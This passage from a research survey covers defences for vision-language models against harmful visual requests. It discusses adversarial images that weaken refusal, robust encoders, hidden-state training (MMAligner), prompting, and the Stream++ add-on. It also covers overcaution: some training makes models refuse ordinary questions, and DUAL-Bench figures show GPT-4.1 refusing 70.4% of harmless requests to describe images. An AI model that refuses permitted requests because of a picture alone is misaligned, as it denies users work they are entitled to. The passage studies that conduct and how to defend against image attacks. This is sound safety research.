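The same extra training made a model with an ordinary encoder worse on both altered and normal pictures. The rest of the model evidently couldn't compensate for the encoder's fragile features. Applying random transformations to each picture before the model receives it is a defence that takes less compute, and it raised an ordinary model's performance from near zero to about the level of the robust models. However, the attacker in that test didn't know about the transformations.

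The robust models also produced much less toxic text when altered pictures accompanied harmful requests, although their training included no safety examples. But misperception may not have caused all of the toxic answers. An altered picture may add a signal to the image tokens that weakens refusal, even while the model still recognises what the picture shows. A robust encoder would block that signal too, so the defence's success doesn't identify which step failed.

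### Training on visual harm

A model that misjudges whether a request is harmful needs training examples in which the picture makes the request harmful, along with examples in which a similar picture doesn't. Without the harmless examples, the model can learn to refuse whenever it receives a picture.

Zhang, Li and colleagues compared several ways of training on such examples. Before any defence, their four open models refused an average of 38% of the harmful test requests. Ordinary fine-tuning on 200 examples raised this to 67%. DREAM, which adds reinforcement learning and uses a larger dataset that breaks down the risks in each picture, reached 92%. Fine-tuning on refusals of harmless requests reached 100% but also made the models refuse many ordinary questions.

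Their own method, MMAligner, trains the hidden states directly. For a request $x$ with a picture, it measures the distance past the refusal threshold $\tau$:

$$\delta(x) = (h(x) - \mu)\cdot \hat{d} - \tau$$

Here $h(x)$ is the hidden state at the chosen layer, $\mu$ is the average state for harmless requests with pictures, and $\hat{d}$ is the refusal direction found with text. For harmful requests, training lowers

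$$L = \lambda_1 \log\big(1 + e^{-\delta(x)}\big) + \lambda_2 \max\big(0, \delta(x)\big)^2$$

The first term pushes the states for harmful requests past the threshold, and the second keeps them from going much further. A separate loss keeps the states for harmless requests close to where they were.

With 200 pairs of examples, this raised average refusal to 99.8% on new requests from the same benchmark. On requests designed to defeat refusal, the refusal rate rose from 43% to 98.5%. The average score on MMBench, a general test of visual skill, fell by about 1.1%. But MMBench contains ordinary questions, so this small loss is weak evidence about how the model handles harmless requests that look suspicious.

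MMAligner may teach the model to judge when a picture makes a request harmful, strengthen the link between that judgement and refusal, or both. Its training labels mark which pictures make a request harmful, and its loss moves the model's state directly toward refusal. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe the method as reactivating an existing mechanism. That fits the small number of examples it needs, but the model could also be learning something new about visual harm.

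Retraining only the projector on the same examples raised average refusal to 71% and lowered MMBench scores by about 10%. Changing the image tokens alone can therefore make an unchanged backbone refuse much more often. Four methods that correct the hidden states without any training, including the one by Zou and colleagues, did worse in this comparison. They reached 56% to 63% refusal and lowered MMBench scores by 21% to 32%. Zou and colleagues had reported almost no loss of visual skill, so the loss probably depends on the model and on how the correction is set up.

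### Connecting recognition to refusal

If a model already recognises the harm, an instruction is the simplest way to get it to act on that judgement. Zhang, Fu and colleagues told their video models to summarise the visual evidence and consider it before deciding whether to help. The rate of harmful answers to harmless questions about harmful videos fell from 48.3% to 0.8%, and to 0.09% when the prompt also included eight examples.

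The weights stayed the same, so the models must already have had most of the information they needed. With eight examples, five of the six models refused at least 98.5% of the requests. But this result may overstate the benefit, because every request came with a harmful video, and a prompt that made a model refuse everything would have scored just as well.

Yang, Chen and Wang instead used the hidden states to link recognizing harm to refusing. Their add-on, Stream++, checks each request's harm score and returns a fixed refusal if the score exceeds a threshold. It also steers the retrained model's hidden states toward those of the original. In live use, harmful answers to openly harmful requests fell by 14 to 46 points in ThinkStream, AURA and LiveStar. Such answers rose in the other three models, most in MMDuet, because Stream++ also makes models answer when they would have stayed silent.

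Stream++ refused 4.8% of harmless requests, whereas the live models alone left 47.2% unanswered. When a request's harm was apparent only from the video, Stream++ changed the rate of harmful answers by only 0.8 points on average. This figure may understate its benefit, because models that had been silent now gave more answers, but a defence that acts on recognised harm can't help much where recognition is weak.

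#### When the link is too strong

A model that refuses whenever an image contains harmful content will also refuse harmless requests about that image. In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) asked 18 models to describe images of harmful written instructions. GPT-4.1 refused 70.4% of the time and GPT-5 only 2.8%. When the written instructions were harmless, they refused at most 0.6% of the time, so difficulty reading the images can't explain the gap.

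Ren and colleagues consider the best response to be a description that omits dangerous details and warns about the content. GPT-5-Nano gave this kind of response most often, in 12.9% of cases. GPT-5 described almost every image but met that standard in only 2.2% of cases, and GPT-4.1 met it in 0.2%. A low refusal rate therefore doesn't show that a model assesses the content well, and a high rate may mean that the model refuses because of the picture, regardless of what the user asked.
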